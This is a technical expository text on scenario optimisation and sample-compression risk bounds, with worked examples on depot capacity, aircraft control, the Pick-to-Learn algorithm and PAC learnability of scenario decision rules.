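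Suppose the complexity is always 6 and there is only one support list. A design based on 500 scenarios then has an average risk of 6/501, or 1.2%, so it can be expected to fail on about six of the 500 test cases, which gives a bound of about 5.3%. If all 1000 scenarios are used in the design, the average risk is 0.6% and the bound is 3.1%. Holding out fewer scenarios doesn't help, because even 200 tests without a failure give a bound of 6.7%.

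In his talk *Learning-based decision-making via sample compression*, Garatti calls holding out data a waste of information. His example is the convex hull of a set of random points, the smallest convex region that contains them. The risk is the probability that a new point falls outside the hull, and the complexity is the number of corners. He compares the bound based on the corners of a hull of 500 points with a test on 500 fresh points, and then builds a hull from 1000 points. Using the second 500 points to build the hull instead of to test it can only enlarge the hull, so the hull of all 1000 points never has a higher risk than the hull of the first 500.

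In robust optimisation, the comparison between using all the data and holding some out is less one-sided. The minimum objective value under 1000 constraints is at least as high as under 500 of them, so holding out half of the data gives a decision with a lower objective value but a higher risk.

A test set gives a better bound than the complexity when the complexity is high but the decision is still safe. In the ecosystem with 50 equally common species, 500 insects will almost certainly include every species, so the biologists lose nothing by designing on half of the catch. If the other 500 insects include no new species, the test gives a bound of 2.7%, compared with 9.8% from the complexity. Heavily degenerate non-convex problems can behave the same way.

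Testing also works for any rule, including rules that violate both the consistency conditions and the 2018 assumption. It doesn't require the user to find a support list, which can matter when each solve takes minutes or hours. If a simulator can supply fresh scenarios, testing takes no data away from the design. The formula above applies only if the test scenarios play no part in the design. It no longer applies if a user sees failures, changes the decision and tests it again on the same scenarios.

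The a posteriori bound is better when data are scarce, the map is consistent and the complexity is small compared with N. Users who cannot tell which method will give the smaller bound can hold out some scenarios, calculate both bounds for the same decision with β/2 each, and report the smaller one. With 500 scenarios for design and 500 for testing, splitting β loosens the bounds slightly, but the decision still uses only half the data.

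## Relaxed constraints, tail averages and extra requirements

Users can penalize violations of troublesome scenarios instead of dropping those scenarios, or judge a decision by the average of its worst cases. Others want to know how well a finished design meets a requirement that wasn't used to make it. The natural decision maps for these problems break at least one of the three consistency conditions, so the complexity-based bounds don't apply to them directly.

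One technique covers all of these cases. The user adds something to the decision, such as a count of failures, so that the enlarged map meets the three conditions. The theory then gives a bound on the risk of the enlarged decision, which also bounds the risk the user cares about because that risk is no greater. The complexity usually rises, because a support list must also reproduce the added part.

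### Paying for violated constraints

Write the requirement as f(x, δ) ≤ 0, where x is the design and f measures how far x falls short when δ occurs. For the depot, f is demand minus capacity. Relaxed scenario optimisation chooses x and N extra numbers ξ_1, ..., ξ_N, none of them negative, to

minimise c(x) + ρ(ξ_1 + ... + ξ_N), subject to f(x, δ_i) ≤ ξ_i for i = 1, ..., N.

At the optimum, ξ_i is zero if x meets the requirement for scenario i, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. The user sets ρ, the penalty per unit of shortfall. As ρ grows, the problem approaches robust optimisation. At ρ = 0, the data do not affect the design.

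The map from scenarios to x is not consistent. Suppose capacity comes in modules of 100 crates, each crate costs 1, and ρ is 0.15. The planner has built for 900 crates, and demand exceeded this on three recorded days. On a new day, demand is 950. Another module would cost 100 and save at most 15 on each of the four days, or 60 in total. Capacity stays at 900 even though the new demand exceeds it, so responsiveness fails.

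Ignoring this can produce a badly wrong bound. With 1000 recorded days and ρ = 0.0005, one more crate of capacity saves at most 0.5, so the planner builds nothing. They would also build nothing without data, so no scenarios are needed to reproduce x. A complexity of 0 would give a risk bound of 1.6% at β = 10^-6, but a depot with no capacity fails every day.

The remedy is to take the pair (x, q) as the decision, where q is the number of recorded scenarios that x violates. Whether the pair is appropriate for a new δ depends only on x, so its risk is the risk of x. The pair meets all three conditions:

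- Reordering the scenarios changes neither x nor q.
- Suppose x meets the requirement for every new scenario. Keeping x and setting the new ξ_i to zero costs no more than before. Any better solution for the longer list would also beat x on the shorter one, because dropping the new penalties cannot raise its cost. So x stays, and q stays with it.
- Suppose x violates a new scenario. Then either x changes, or it stays and q goes up.

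*Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) uses this pair to prove that the bound ε(k) from the previous section holds for any functions c and f. Earlier results for the relaxed problem required both functions to be convex in x. They also required that, for any fixed x, a new scenario has zero probability of lying exactly on the boundary between meeting the requirement and failing it.

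### What the relaxed decision depends on

A sub-list that reproduces (x, q) must contain every violated scenario, or the count at x would be too low. It must also lead to the same x. The complexity is therefore the number of violated scenarios plus the fewest others needed to recover x. For the planner who builds nothing, the complexity is 1000 and the bound is correctly 100%.

Finding the smallest set of additional scenarios can be hard, but the greedy algorithm gives a safe upper bound on the count. It only has to try removing the scenarios that x satisfies, because the violated ones are counted anyway.

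Now suppose the planner can build any capacity. Each extra crate costs 1 and saves ρ on every recorded day when demand still exceeds capacity, so the planner adds crates while more than 1/ρ days are over capacity. With ρ = 0.18, the planner stops at the sixth-largest demand, leaving five days over capacity. The six days with the largest demand would give the same result on their own, so the complexity is 6. The table below is for 1000 days and β = 10^-6. Its capacity column shows roughly what the planner would build if demand were normally distributed with mean 500 and standard deviation 100.

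| Price of shortfall, ρ | Recorded days over capacity | Complexity | Typical capacity | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 825 | 2.0% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3 | 780 | 2.5% |
| 0.18 | 5 | 6 | 755 | 3.1% |
| 0.095 | 10 | 11 | 730 | 4.0% |
| 0.049 | 20 | 21 | 705 | 5.7% |

A planner can use such a table to choose ρ, as long as they multiply β by the number of values they tried.

### Why the observed failure rate is too low

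At ρ = 0.18 the complexity is always 6, so the average risk is 6/1001, or 0.6%. The capacity was too small on 0.5% of the recorded days, but this figure understates the risk because the optimisation sets the capacity exactly equal to the sixth-largest demand, and that day counts as a success.

The difference is small with one variable but can be large with many. Suppose a design with many variables violates 10 of 1000 scenarios and needs 40 others to determine x. The observed failure rate is 1.0%, but if the problem is non-degenerate, the two-sided theorem puts the risk between 2.0% and 9.9% at β = 10^-6.

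Garatti and Campi call the observed rate a biased estimate that can be "severely misleading", because the optimisation steers x towards designs that do well on the recorded scenarios and does not account for new ones.

### Problems that may have no solution

Relaxed problems always have a feasible solution because the ξ_i can be as large as necessary, but robust problems may have none. If the lorry from the earlier example has to leave by 9:00, a long enough record of bridge closures may rule out every departure time.

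As with the second-largest-demand rule, the remedy is to use the data themselves as the decision when the rule gives none, and to count that decision as inappropriate for every δ. This works for any rule that gives no decision for some lists, as long as the rule meets the three conditions on the lists where it does give one.

To see why, suppose first that there is no answer yet. The stand-in decision is inappropriate for every new scenario, so it should change, and it does, either to a longer collection of data or to a proper answer. Now suppose there is an answer and a new scenario makes the problem infeasible. If the old answer were appropriate for that scenario, it would still be feasible, so the decision should change, and it does.

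When there is no answer, only the full list reproduces the stand-in decision, so the complexity is N and the bound is 100%. For the proper answers, the guarantee becomes

P^N{a decision exists and V(z_N) > ε(s*_N)} ≤ β.

This limits the probability that a decision exists and its bound is false. Among only the records for which a decision exists, the fraction with a false bound can exceed β. If one record in a thousand leads to a decision, that fraction could be as high as 1000β. With β = 10^-6 this is still only 0.1%, but a user who expects the problem to be infeasible most of the time should choose a smaller β.

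### Averaging the worst cases

Some problems have no constraints, only a cost c(x, δ) that depends on the uncertain element, such as the loss on a portfolio. Worst-case optimisation minimises the largest recorded cost over x. Minimising the Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is less extreme because it minimises the average of the q largest recorded costs for each x. With q = 1, the two methods are the same.

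Let h be the q-th largest recorded cost at the chosen x, and let v be the average of the q largest. The user wants to know the probability that a new case δ costs more than h. The enlarged decision is the triple (x, h, v), which is appropriate for δ if c(x, δ) ≤ h.

Confirmation holds because new costs of at most h leave the q largest costs at x unchanged. At any other decision, the average of the q largest costs cannot fall, so x remains the best choice. Responsiveness holds because if a new cost exceeds h, either x changes or the new cost replaces a smaller one among the q largest, which raises v.

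The triple must include v because a new cost can change v without changing h. For example, if the two largest costs are both 870 and q = 2, a new cost of 900 raises v from 870 to 885 but leaves h at 870. The same kind of tie made the rule based on the second-largest demand fail.

If N is less than q, the average of the q largest values is undefined, so the device for missing decisions applies. Otherwise, the decision always exists and the usual guarantee holds.

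A support list has to contain q scenarios with the largest costs, or v would be too low, together with any others that determine x. Suppose a saver divides money between two funds, using 1000 past periods and q = 20. The average of the 20 largest losses is a piecewise linear function of the split, with kinks where two periods tie for 20th place. Unless it is best to put everything in one fund, the average is lowest at one of these kinks. The complexity is then 21, counting the 19 periods with larger losses and the two that tie. At β = 10^-6, the probability of a loss greater than h is at most 5.7%. Losses exceeded h in 1.9% of the past periods.

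Users may want q to grow with the data, for example 10 of 100 scenarios and 11 of 110. A family of maps with a changing q breaks confirmation, because a harmless new scenario can raise q and change the decision. The theory still applies, because a user with 100 scenarios runs only M_100, and the theory requires only that some consistent family contain this map. Keeping q at 10 for every other list length gives such a family, and the user never has to run its other maps. The same reasoning applies to other rules that change a setting with N.

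### A tail average as a constraint

*A Scenario-Based Approach for Stochastic Economic Model Predictive Control* (Arastou, Carè and colleagues, 2025) studies a water company that buys electricity for its pumps at market prices. The company wants the pumping schedule with the lowest average cost over its price scenarios. It also requires the average of the k largest costs to stay below a limit.

The results for CVaR don't apply here because the company minimises the average cost and uses the tail average only as a constraint. Any new price scenario, even a low-cost one, changes the average cost and so can change the schedule. Adding one or two numbers to the decision won't fix this.

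Arastou and colleagues replace the schedule with a surface over all possible schedules. Its height at each schedule u is L_k(u), the k-th largest recorded cost of u. A new price scenario contradicts the surface if at least one schedule u costs more than L_k(u) under it, and the surface then rises at each such u. If every schedule u costs at most L_k(u), the surface stays the same. The map from scenarios to surfaces is therefore consistent.

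The bound also applies to the schedule u* that the company chose. The average of the k largest recorded costs at u* is at least L_k(u*), the smallest of the k. If a new cost at u* exceeds that average, it also exceeds L_k(u*), so the new scenario contradicts the surface. If k' scenarios determine the surface, the probability of this is at most ε(k'). The argument works however the company chose u*.

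The drawback is that k' may be large, because it includes every scenario that is among the k most expensive for at least one schedule. With many pumps and hours, there are also too many schedules to check them all. Arastou and colleagues sample schedules at random, collect the scenarios that are among the k most expensive for any of them, and test the collection on new random schedules. They repeat this until the tests rarely find a new scenario. They point out that the statistical guarantee for a single test doesn't extend to a collection that has been through several tests. If the procedure misses some scenarios, the stated bound on the risk may be too low.

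### Certifying a requirement after the design

The largest-demand rule isn't consistent with a requirement of 10% spare room, so its complexity of 1 gives no bound on how often that room will be missing. A capacity of 870 crates leaves enough room only on days when demand is at most 791.

Carè and colleagues solve this by adding a count to the decision. The map must be consistent with the original requirement, which they call baseline appropriateness. The second requirement, post-design appropriateness, can be anything. The enlarged decision is (z, c), where c is the number of recorded scenarios for which z fails the second requirement, and it is appropriate for δ only if z meets both requirements.

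If z meets both requirements for every new scenario, neither z nor c changes. If z fails the first for some new scenario, z changes because the original map is responsive. If it fails only the second, c increases. The enlarged map is therefore consistent, and its complexity s⁺ gives a bound on the probability of failing at least one requirement. The probability of failing the second requirement cannot be greater, so with confidence 1 − β it is at most ε(s⁺).

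To find a safe value for s⁺, the user takes a support list for the original decision and adds every other recorded scenario that fails the second requirement. If six recorded days had a demand above 791, including the day with 870, then s⁺ is 6. The planner can then report, without collecting new data, that the spare room will be missing on at most 3.1% of days.

### An aircraft and a pendulum

Carè and colleagues test the method on a standard control problem, the sideways motion of an aircraft, with seven uncertain parameters in the aircraft's dynamics. H2 control seeks a feedback controller with a low total cost, which adds up the aircraft's deviations and the effort of the rudder and ailerons over time. Using 2000 simulated sets of parameters, they solved a convex program that gave a controller whose cost is at most 12.04 for every set. The support list had four scenarios, so at β = 10^-7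 the design's constraint fails for a new aircraft with probability at most 1.53%.

Since 12.04 was fairly high, they asked how often the cost would exceed 80% of it, or 9.63. The stricter constraint that guarantees a cost of at most 9.63 failed for 71 of the 2000 scenarios. So s⁺ is at most 75, and the probability of a cost above 9.63 is at most 6.94%.

The second example uses the method to check a shortcut. A controller has to hold an inverted pendulum upright when its mass, length and friction are uncertain. How fast and how smoothly the pendulum settles depends on the poles of the controlled system, which are the roots of a polynomial. Every pole should have a real part of at most −0.7 and a damping coefficient of at least 0.5. The poles are hard to optimise directly because roots depend on a polynomial's coefficients in a complicated way. Carè and colleagues instead solved a linear program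 that makes the coefficients as close as possible to those of a reference polynomial with well-placed roots.

Eight of the 2000 scenarios determined the design. With β = 10^-5, the theory for the original requirement gives an upper bound of 1.64% on the probability that the coefficients leave their computed ranges. This bound alone doesn't show where the poles are. Counting the scenarios with misplaced poles raised the complexity to 199.

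If the original problem is non-degenerate, the probability of failing the second requirement also has a lower bound. The probability of failing at least one requirement is at most the sum of the two separate probabilities, so we can subtract the upper bound for the original requirement from the lower bound for the pair, which here gives 6.71% − 1.64% = 5.07%. When the second requirement is stricter than the first, as for the aircraft, the lower bound for the pair applies to it directly.

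Because the second requirement plays no part in the design, the engineer can try several without solving the linear program again:

| Largest real part allowed | Complexity | Lower bound on the risk | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 199 | 5.07% | 13.91% |
| −0.6 | 130 | 2.32% | 9.85% |
| −0.5 | 46 | 0% | 4.66% |
| −0.4 | 14 | 0% | 2.17% |

Carè and colleagues report 13.56% as the upper end of the first interval, but their formula gives that value for a complexity of 193, so the figure seems to be a mistake. Each interval holds with confidence 1 − 2β. Loosening the limit from −0.7 to −0.4 makes the pendulum take about 75% longer to settle, so the engineer has to choose between a much safer claim and a faster system.

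### The whole distribution of a cost

When a decision has a cost f(z, δ), the second requirement can be that the cost is at most ℓ, for any threshold ℓ. The risk of failing this requirement is 1 − F(ℓ), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the cost, so an upper bound on the risk gives a lower bound on F(ℓ).

Carè and colleagues repeat this for a grid of thresholds that the user fixes in advance. With h thresholds, all the bounds hold simultaneously with confidence at least 1 − hβ. Since F never decreases, a lower bound at one threshold also holds up to the next, so the bounds form a staircase below the whole curve. If the original problem is non-degenerate, the lower bounds on the risk give a second staircase above the curve. Garatti and Campi had built a lower staircase for relaxed problems in 2023, using the values of f in the record as thresholds.

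Carè and colleagues use the two staircases to compare two values of ρ. The task is to choose five inputs, each between −10 and 10, that bring a system with two state variables as close as possible to the origin. The system's dynamics are random, and 1000 simulated versions serve as scenarios. The design includes a distance h, and a scenario is satisfied if the final state is within h of the origin on each axis.

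With ρ = 1, the relaxed solution matched the robust one, with h = 0.15 and no violations. With ρ = 0.05, h fell to 0.07, but the solution violated 18 scenarios. Each design used 100 thresholds with β = 10^-7, so each pair of staircases holds with confidence 1 − 10^-5.

The staircases show that with the cautious design (ρ = 1) the final distance is mostly above 0.05, because the inputs guard against a few extreme systems. With ρ = 0.05, most distances are between 0 and 0.05, though the largest may be larger than with ρ = 1. Carè and colleagues also simulated 100,000 new systems, and for both designs the measured curves lay between the staircases.

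### Several requirements, each with its own data

The managers of a company's 40 depots may keep separate records. The consistency conditions extend to a map that takes m labelled records at once, one for each requirement. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* uses this extension to bound the risks. All scenarios, within and across records, are drawn independently from P.

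The individual risk V_i(z) is the probability that z fails requirement i for a new δ. The joint risk is the probability that z fails at least one of the m requirements. The complexity is now a list of m numbers, one for each record. Each number counts the scenarios in that record whose removal alone would change the decision. The theory assumes non-degeneracy, so these support scenarios together reproduce the decision.

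One way to bound the joint risk is to treat the requirements separately. If all records but one stay fixed, the decision depends on that record through an ordinary consistent map, so the earlier theory bounds its individual risk. With a confidence parameter of β/m for each of the m requirements, the sum of the individual bounds is a bound on the joint risk.

Suppose each of the 40 depots has 1500 recorded days and a capacity equal to its own largest demand, so each record has one support scenario. At β = 10^-7, each depot's risk is at most 1.74%, and these bounds sum to 69.7%. This is far too pessimistic, since each risk averages 1/1501 and the sum of all 40 averages 2.7%. The risks would sum to 69.7% only if all 40 managers had been extremely unlucky at once.

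When all the records have the same length, a short argument shows how much we gain by treating the requirements jointly. We group the i-th scenarios from all the records into the i-th bundle, which gives 1500 bundles. A bundle confirms the decision if each of its scenarios does so for its own requirement. The bundles are i.i.d., and the map from bundles to decisions meets the three conditions. The 40 support scenarios lie in at most 40 bundles, so the complexity is at most 40.

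With N = 1500 and k = 40, the function ε(k) gives 5.9%. A new bundle therefore contradicts the decision with probability at most 5.9%. It confirms the decision with probability

(1 − V_1)(1 − V_2) ... (1 − V_40),

so this product is at least 94.1%. Under that limit, the sum of the individual risks is largest when they are all equal, and it then comes to about 6.1%. The joint risk can't be greater than the sum.

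The multi-criteria theorem also handles records of different lengths and accounts for how the support scenarios are spread across them. For the same numbers, it gives 6.04%, compared with 69.7% from separate bounds.

The advantage grows with the number of requirements. For 1000 scenarios per record, at most 100 support scenarios in total and β = 10^-5, the bound for one requirement is 15.8%. The sum of separate bounds passes 100% at about 50 requirements. The joint bound levels off at about 17.2%, however many requirements there are, because the sum of the V_i is at most minus the natural logarithm of the product above, and −ln(1 − 0.158) is 0.172. This levelling off depends on the total number of support scenarios staying fixed, as it does in a convex problem when all the requirements concern the same few variables. With the 40 depots the total grows, because each new depot adds a variable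 and a support scenario.

The joint bound is less useful to someone who cares about one particular requirement. It allows any single V_i to be as high as 5.9% if the others are close to zero, whereas the separate bound for that depot was 1.74%. Other versions of the theorem keep each limit close to its separate bound and exclude only combinations in which many risks are high together. There is no known efficient way to compute these regions for many requirements.

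Adding up individual risks also gives too loose a bound on the joint risk when the requirements tend to fail together, for instance if a holiday overloads all 40 depots on the same day. If all the managers recorded the same 1500 days, the multi-criteria theory's assumption of independent records fails, but the managers don't need that theory. They can treat each day as one scenario and call a set of capacities appropriate for that day if every depot copes. The single-requirement theory then bounds the joint risk directly, at 5.9%.

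## Learning algorithms and other maps that break the conditions

Training a neural network means adjusting its numerical weights until it does well on a list of examples. Each example, such as a photograph with its correct label, is a scenario, and the trained network is the decision. Almost every example changes the weights a little, including examples the network already classified correctly, so confirmation fails. Many training algorithms also process the examples one after another, so the result depends on their order. In general only the full list reproduces the weights, so the complexity is N and the bound on the risk is 100%, even though the network may classify nearly every new photograph correctly.

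### Selecting the data that matter

Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, study the selection of data separately from the decision. A compression function c takes a list D of scenarios and returns a sub-list c(D). The order of the list does not matter, but repeated scenarios count separately. For the depot, c(D) could be the busiest day. The quantity of interest is the probability that one new observation changes the selection:

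φ(D) = P{δ : c(c(D), δ) ≠ c(D)}.

Here the new scenario δ is added to the selected scenarios rather than to the full list. If demand on the busiest day was 870 crates, φ(D) is the probability that a new demand exceeds 870, which is also the risk of the largest-demand rule.

The function c has the preference property if every list between c(D) and D leads to the same selection c(D). Equivalently, if c does not select a sub-list, it cannot select that sub-list after another scenario is added. Learning theorists had already studied this property under the name stability. Selecting the busiest day has the property, but selecting the middle day does not. With demands of 400, 600 and 800, the middle one is 600. With only 400 and 600 there are two middle days, and a rule that then takes the lower one selects 400, although 600 is still in the list.

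Campi and Garatti prove that for any function with the preference property, φ(D) exceeds ε(k) with probability at most β, where k is the length of c(D) and ε is the function from the a posteriori guarantee.

The theorem covers consistent decision maps. Let c return the shortest support list, with ties settled by a fixed ranking. Every list between the support list and the full list gives the same decision, so the same support list stays first in the ranking and preference holds. A new scenario that contradicts the decision must also change the selection, because the old selection would still give the old decision. The risk is therefore at most φ(D). The theorem also applies to other functions, because it doesn't involve a decision, cost or requirement.

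To bound a trained model's risk, the user needs a selected list from which the model can be rebuilt. Suppose the planner builds for the second-largest demand but selects only the busiest day. If the two largest demands are 900 and 870, a new demand of 890 exceeds the capacity of 870 but leaves the selection unchanged, so φ(D) is lower than the risk.

The user must also add every example that the model gets wrong and is not already on the list. This again enlarges the decision. If the model depends on 8 examples and gets 3 others wrong, then k is 11. The longer selection still has the preference property, because any list that contains it gives the same model and also contains all of that model's errors.

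### Pick-to-Learn

Most training algorithms have no short list from which the model can be rebuilt. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, create one by putting a loop around the trainer. The user supplies an initial model, a trainer, a score for how badly a model handles an example, and a threshold for what is acceptable. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with the initial model and an empty training list.
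2. Among the examples not on the training list, find the one that the current model handles worst.
3. If the model handles that example acceptably, stop.
4. Otherwise add it to the training list, retrain on the list and return to step 2.

The output is the final model and its training list T, which is the selected list.

The depot planner can apply this loop to the average-demand rule, which breaks the consistency conditions. The loop starts with zero capacity, scores each day by its shortfall, and accepts any capacity that meets demand. It first selects the busiest day, which has a demand of 870. The average over that single day is 870, which is enough capacity for every other day, so the loop stops. The loop therefore turns the average-demand rule into the largest-demand rule.

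The loop has the preference property because, if it picks the list T from the data D, it also picks T from any list V that contains T and is contained in D. The runs on D and V start with the same model. The example in D that this model handles worst is in T, so it is also in V and is the worst there too. Both runs pick it and train on identical lists, so they get the same second model. The same argument applies at each step until the last model, which handles everything else in D acceptably, and so everything else in V. The run on V therefore stops at the same point and returns T.

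This argument assumes only one thing about the trainer, that identical ordered lists give identical models. The trainer can be any algorithm, as long as the user fixes its random seed and breaks ties in the score by a fixed rule.

Suppose the final model handles a new example unacceptably. If the algorithm runs on T together with this example, it either picks the example along the way or reaches the same final model and must pick it then. The selection changes in both cases, so the risk is at most φ(D). If k is the length of T, ε(k) bounds φ(D) and therefore the risk.

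A new photograph can also change the selection without being an error, because it may be the hardest one for an early, crude model and easy for the final one. φ(D) can therefore be higher than the risk. Paccagnan and colleagues identify this as the only source of looseness in their bound on the risk. A better initial model reduces this looseness because fewer picks are needed. The user can train the initial model on part of the data, but those examples no longer count towards N.

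### The 2023 experiments

The first test used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. A network with three hidden layers of 600 nodes was trained to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. To imitate a shortage of data, Paccagnan and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into 60 sets of 1000 and ran each method on every set. They then estimated the true error on 10,000 images that no method had used.

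They compared Pick-to-Learn with hold-out testing and with a PAC-Bayes method. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a model drawn at random from a distribution and depend on how far training has moved that distribution from a starting one. The table gives averages at β = 3.5%, using for each method the data split that gave its best bound.

| Method | Data used for training or pretraining | Bound on the error | Measured error | Time per run |
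|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 50% | 14.3% | 7.2% | 2 min 1 s |
| Hold-out test | 70% | 12.9% | 7.9% | 5 s |
| PAC-Bayes | 60% | 17.7% | 8.8% | 4 min 1 s |

The hold-out test gave the lowest bound, and Pick-to-Learn gave the most accurate model. The Pick-to-Learn model's measured error was about the same whatever share of the data went into pretraining, and it matched the error of a network trained on all 1000 images.

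The second test was to predict a number from 200 noisy points on a wavy curve, and a prediction counted as an error if it was off by more than 0.1. Pick-to-Learn had a bound of 17.2% and a measured error of 6.4%, against 25.0% and 17.3% for the hold-out test. The noise alone pushes about 4.6% of points more than 0.1 from the curve, so the Pick-to-Learn model was close to the best possible. Paccagnan and colleagues concede that part of the gap between the methods may come from the trainer, gradient descent, which does not directly optimize for errors below 0.1. Pick-to-Learn's loop does so by repeatedly adding the points with the worst predictions to the training set.

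The loop retrains after every pick, so it suits small data sets. Paccagnan and colleagues mention tests that bombard a spacesuit with particles, where every data point can be quite costly. Adding several examples in each round saves time and preserves the guarantee, though the list may become longer than necessary.

### Stopping early, and later uses

*Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024), which derives bounds for non-binary losses, states that Campi and Garatti's bound requires a model that makes no errors on examples outside the selected list. Campi and Garatti's theorem about added errors removes this restriction. For example, if a user with 1000 examples stops after selecting 40, and the model gets 10 of the others wrong, then k = 40 + 10 = 50, and the bound on the risk at β = 10^-6 is 9.8%.

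The user has to set the maximum number of picks in advance. The rule "stop when at most 10 errors remain" would break preference, because a shorter list contains fewer errors at each stage, so the loop could stop sooner.

*Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) uses Pick-to-Learn for models that learn tasks one after another. Other work from 2025 applies it to Gaussian processes, a statistical method for predicting functions, and to controller design.

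### Whether anyone can lower the bound

Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, prove that the bound given by ε(k) is tight by constructing a case in which it fails with probability arbitrarily close to β.

The scenarios are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For a tiny η > 0, the rule sorts them and keeps the smallest if it is at most ε(0) + η, the next if it is at most ε(1) + η, and so on until the first failure. If the rule stops early, having kept k < N numbers, a new number changes the selection exactly when it is at most ε(k) + η. The probability of a change is then ε(k) + η, just above the bound ε(k). As η shrinks to zero, the probability of stopping early approaches β.

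Lowering any one of the thresholds would make the rule stop early more often, and the bound would fail with probability greater than β. So no valid bound can be lower than ε(k) at one complexity without being higher at another. This applies to scenario decisions too, because the kept list can serve as the decision of a consistent map.

Trade-offs between complexities are still possible. The proof of the a posteriori bound compares the full list of N scenarios with shorter lists of every length m and weights each length equally. Two recent results instead put all the weight on a single length.

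The first is for users who know beforehand that the complexity never exceeds d. When there can be several support lists, the binomial sum from the a priori theory may fail, as in the lyrebird example. Berger (2025), in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*, proves that the risk still exceeds ε with probability at most

C(N, d) (1 − ε)^(N−m) / C(m, d),

for any m from d to N, so the user can choose the m that makes this smallest. The proof makes the same comparison between lists of m and N scenarios as before. For two scenarios in the lyrebird example, the only choice is m = 2, and the formula gives 1, so it claims nothing. The table compares the bounds for N = 1000, d = 10 and β = 10^-6.

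| Method | Allows several support lists | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with m = d only | Yes | 6.6% |
| ε(10), equal weight on every m | Yes | 3.8% |
| Berger, best single m (about 275) | Yes | 3.6% |
| Binomial sum | Not in general | 3.2% |

The second result concerns very large data sets. As N grows, ε(k) approaches k/N, but the gap can shrink as slowly as √(ln N / N). The error in estimating the probability of a fixed event, such as a coin landing heads, from its observed frequency shrinks faster, like 1/√N. Garatti and Campi (2026) achieve this rate for trained models in *Learning by Compression* by choosing m = N − √N, rounded to a whole number. With probability at least 1 − β, the risk is then at most k/N plus the larger of 1/√N and 2 ln(1/β)/√N.

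They note that their choice is usually worse for moderate N. With 1000 scenarios, β = 10^-6 and a complexity of 0, even the exact form of their bound is 36%, compared with 1.6% for ε(0).

Garatti and Campi also compare k/N with the training error, the share of examples in the data that the model gets wrong. Their examples use convex hulls, which contain all the points that generate them and so always have a training error of zero. For points drawn evenly from a ball in four dimensions, the number of corners grows like N^(3/5), so the risk shrinks only like N^(−2/5), while the training error stays at zero. If the points lie on a circle, every new point falls outside the hull, so the risk is 100%. The training error is still zero, but the complexity is N.

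### Which rules become safe with enough data

A bound that depends on the observed complexity may stay high however much data the user collects. By contrast, a rule is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for every ε and β, there is a number of scenarios beyond which the risk exceeds ε with probability at most β, whatever the distribution. In *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, Berger and Jungers (2025) ask which rules have this property, among those whose decision is appropriate for every observed scenario.

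Theorists already knew two sufficient conditions for a rule to be PAC. One is a fixed limit on the number of scenarios needed to rebuild the decision. The other is that the set of decisions the rule can return has a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how rich the set is. A set of decisions shatters a group of scenarios if, for every subset of the group, some decision is appropriate for exactly the scenarios in that subset. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the set can shatter. For depot capacities it is 1, because any capacity that is enough for a demand of 900 is also enough for a demand of 500.

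For families of classifiers, a finite VC dimension is necessary as well as sufficient. Berger and Jungers show that neither condition is necessary for scenario rules. They construct a convex problem with two variables whose possible solutions have infinite VC dimension. The scenario rule for this problem is still PAC, because two scenarios always determine the solution.

The other condition, a limit on complexity, can fail even when a rule satisfies all three consistency conditions. Suppose each scenario is a whole number that the decision must avoid, and the rule returns the smallest number not yet seen. After observing 0, 1, 2, ..., 49, it returns 50, and it needs all fifty numbers to do so. Longer sequences of this kind require more numbers, so the complexity has no limit.

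This rule is PAC. A decision x fails only when the new scenario equals x, so a risk above ε requires an unseen number with probability above ε. Fewer than 1/ε numbers have probability above ε, and each goes unseen in N draws with probability below (1 − ε)^N. The chance of a risk above ε is therefore at most (1 − ε)^N / ε. With N = 1000 and β = 10^-6, this gives a risk bound of 1.8% at every complexity, while ε(50) is 9.8%.

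The same calculation applies to a rule that returns one plus the sum of all the numbers seen. Berger and Jungers prove that this decision cannot be rebuilt from any limited selection of the numbers, even with a separate reconstruction procedure. They leave open whether such an example exists among rules that satisfy confirmation.

They also find that a PAC rule cannot itself shatter groups of scenarios of every size. A rule shatters a group if, for any list drawn from the group, its decision is appropriate for the scenarios on the list and for no others in the group. To prove the result, take a shattered group of 2N scenarios and make them equally likely. A record of N scenarios contains at most half of the group, and the decision fails for all the rest, so the risk is at least 50%.

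The insect survey is such a rule. With 2000 equally common species and 1000 insects, at least half of the species will be missing from the list. A user can still apply the a posteriori bound, but it would be about 79% or more, because the catch would contain about 787 species and ε(k) is never below k/N.

The condition is not sufficient. Suppose a survey lists every species except ants until it catches an ant, and from then on lists only the species it has caught. This rule cannot shatter three species, because a survey that has caught only one non-ant species also lists all the other non-ants. But if half of all insects are ants and the other half belong to an enormous number of rare species, the risk will almost certainly be close to 50%, even after the survey has caught thousands of insects.

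Berger and Jungers apply their results to a robot that must find a short path past a barrier whose angle varies at random. Choosing the shortest parabola that avoids all the observed barriers is a PAC rule, because a single barrier that touches the parabola is enough to determine it, but choosing the shortest path of any shape is not. Restricting the path to parabolas may make it longer, but guarantees that enough data will make it safe.

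### Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds and scenario bounds

A finite VC dimension also gives a numerical bound. In a standard version, some decision that fits all N scenarios has a risk above ε with probability at most

2 S 2^(−εN/2),

where S is the largest number of different parts that the decisions can pick out of 2N scenarios. For depot capacities S is 2N + 1, and with N = 1000 and β = 10^-6 the bound on the risk is 6.4%, compared with 1.4% from the planner's own calculation. The VC bound covers every decision that fits the data, however the user chose it, so it is useful when nobody knows how a solver picks among them.

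*A Survey on Scenario Theory, Complexity, and Compression-Based Learning and Generalization* (Rocchetta, Mey and Oliehoek, 2023) compares the two kinds of bound on support vector machines. A support vector machine sorts examples into two classes with a flat boundary, placed to make the empty margin on either side as wide as possible. In the hard-margin version, every example must lie outside the margin on its own side. The soft-margin version allows violations but adds a penalty for each, as relaxed scenario optimisation does.

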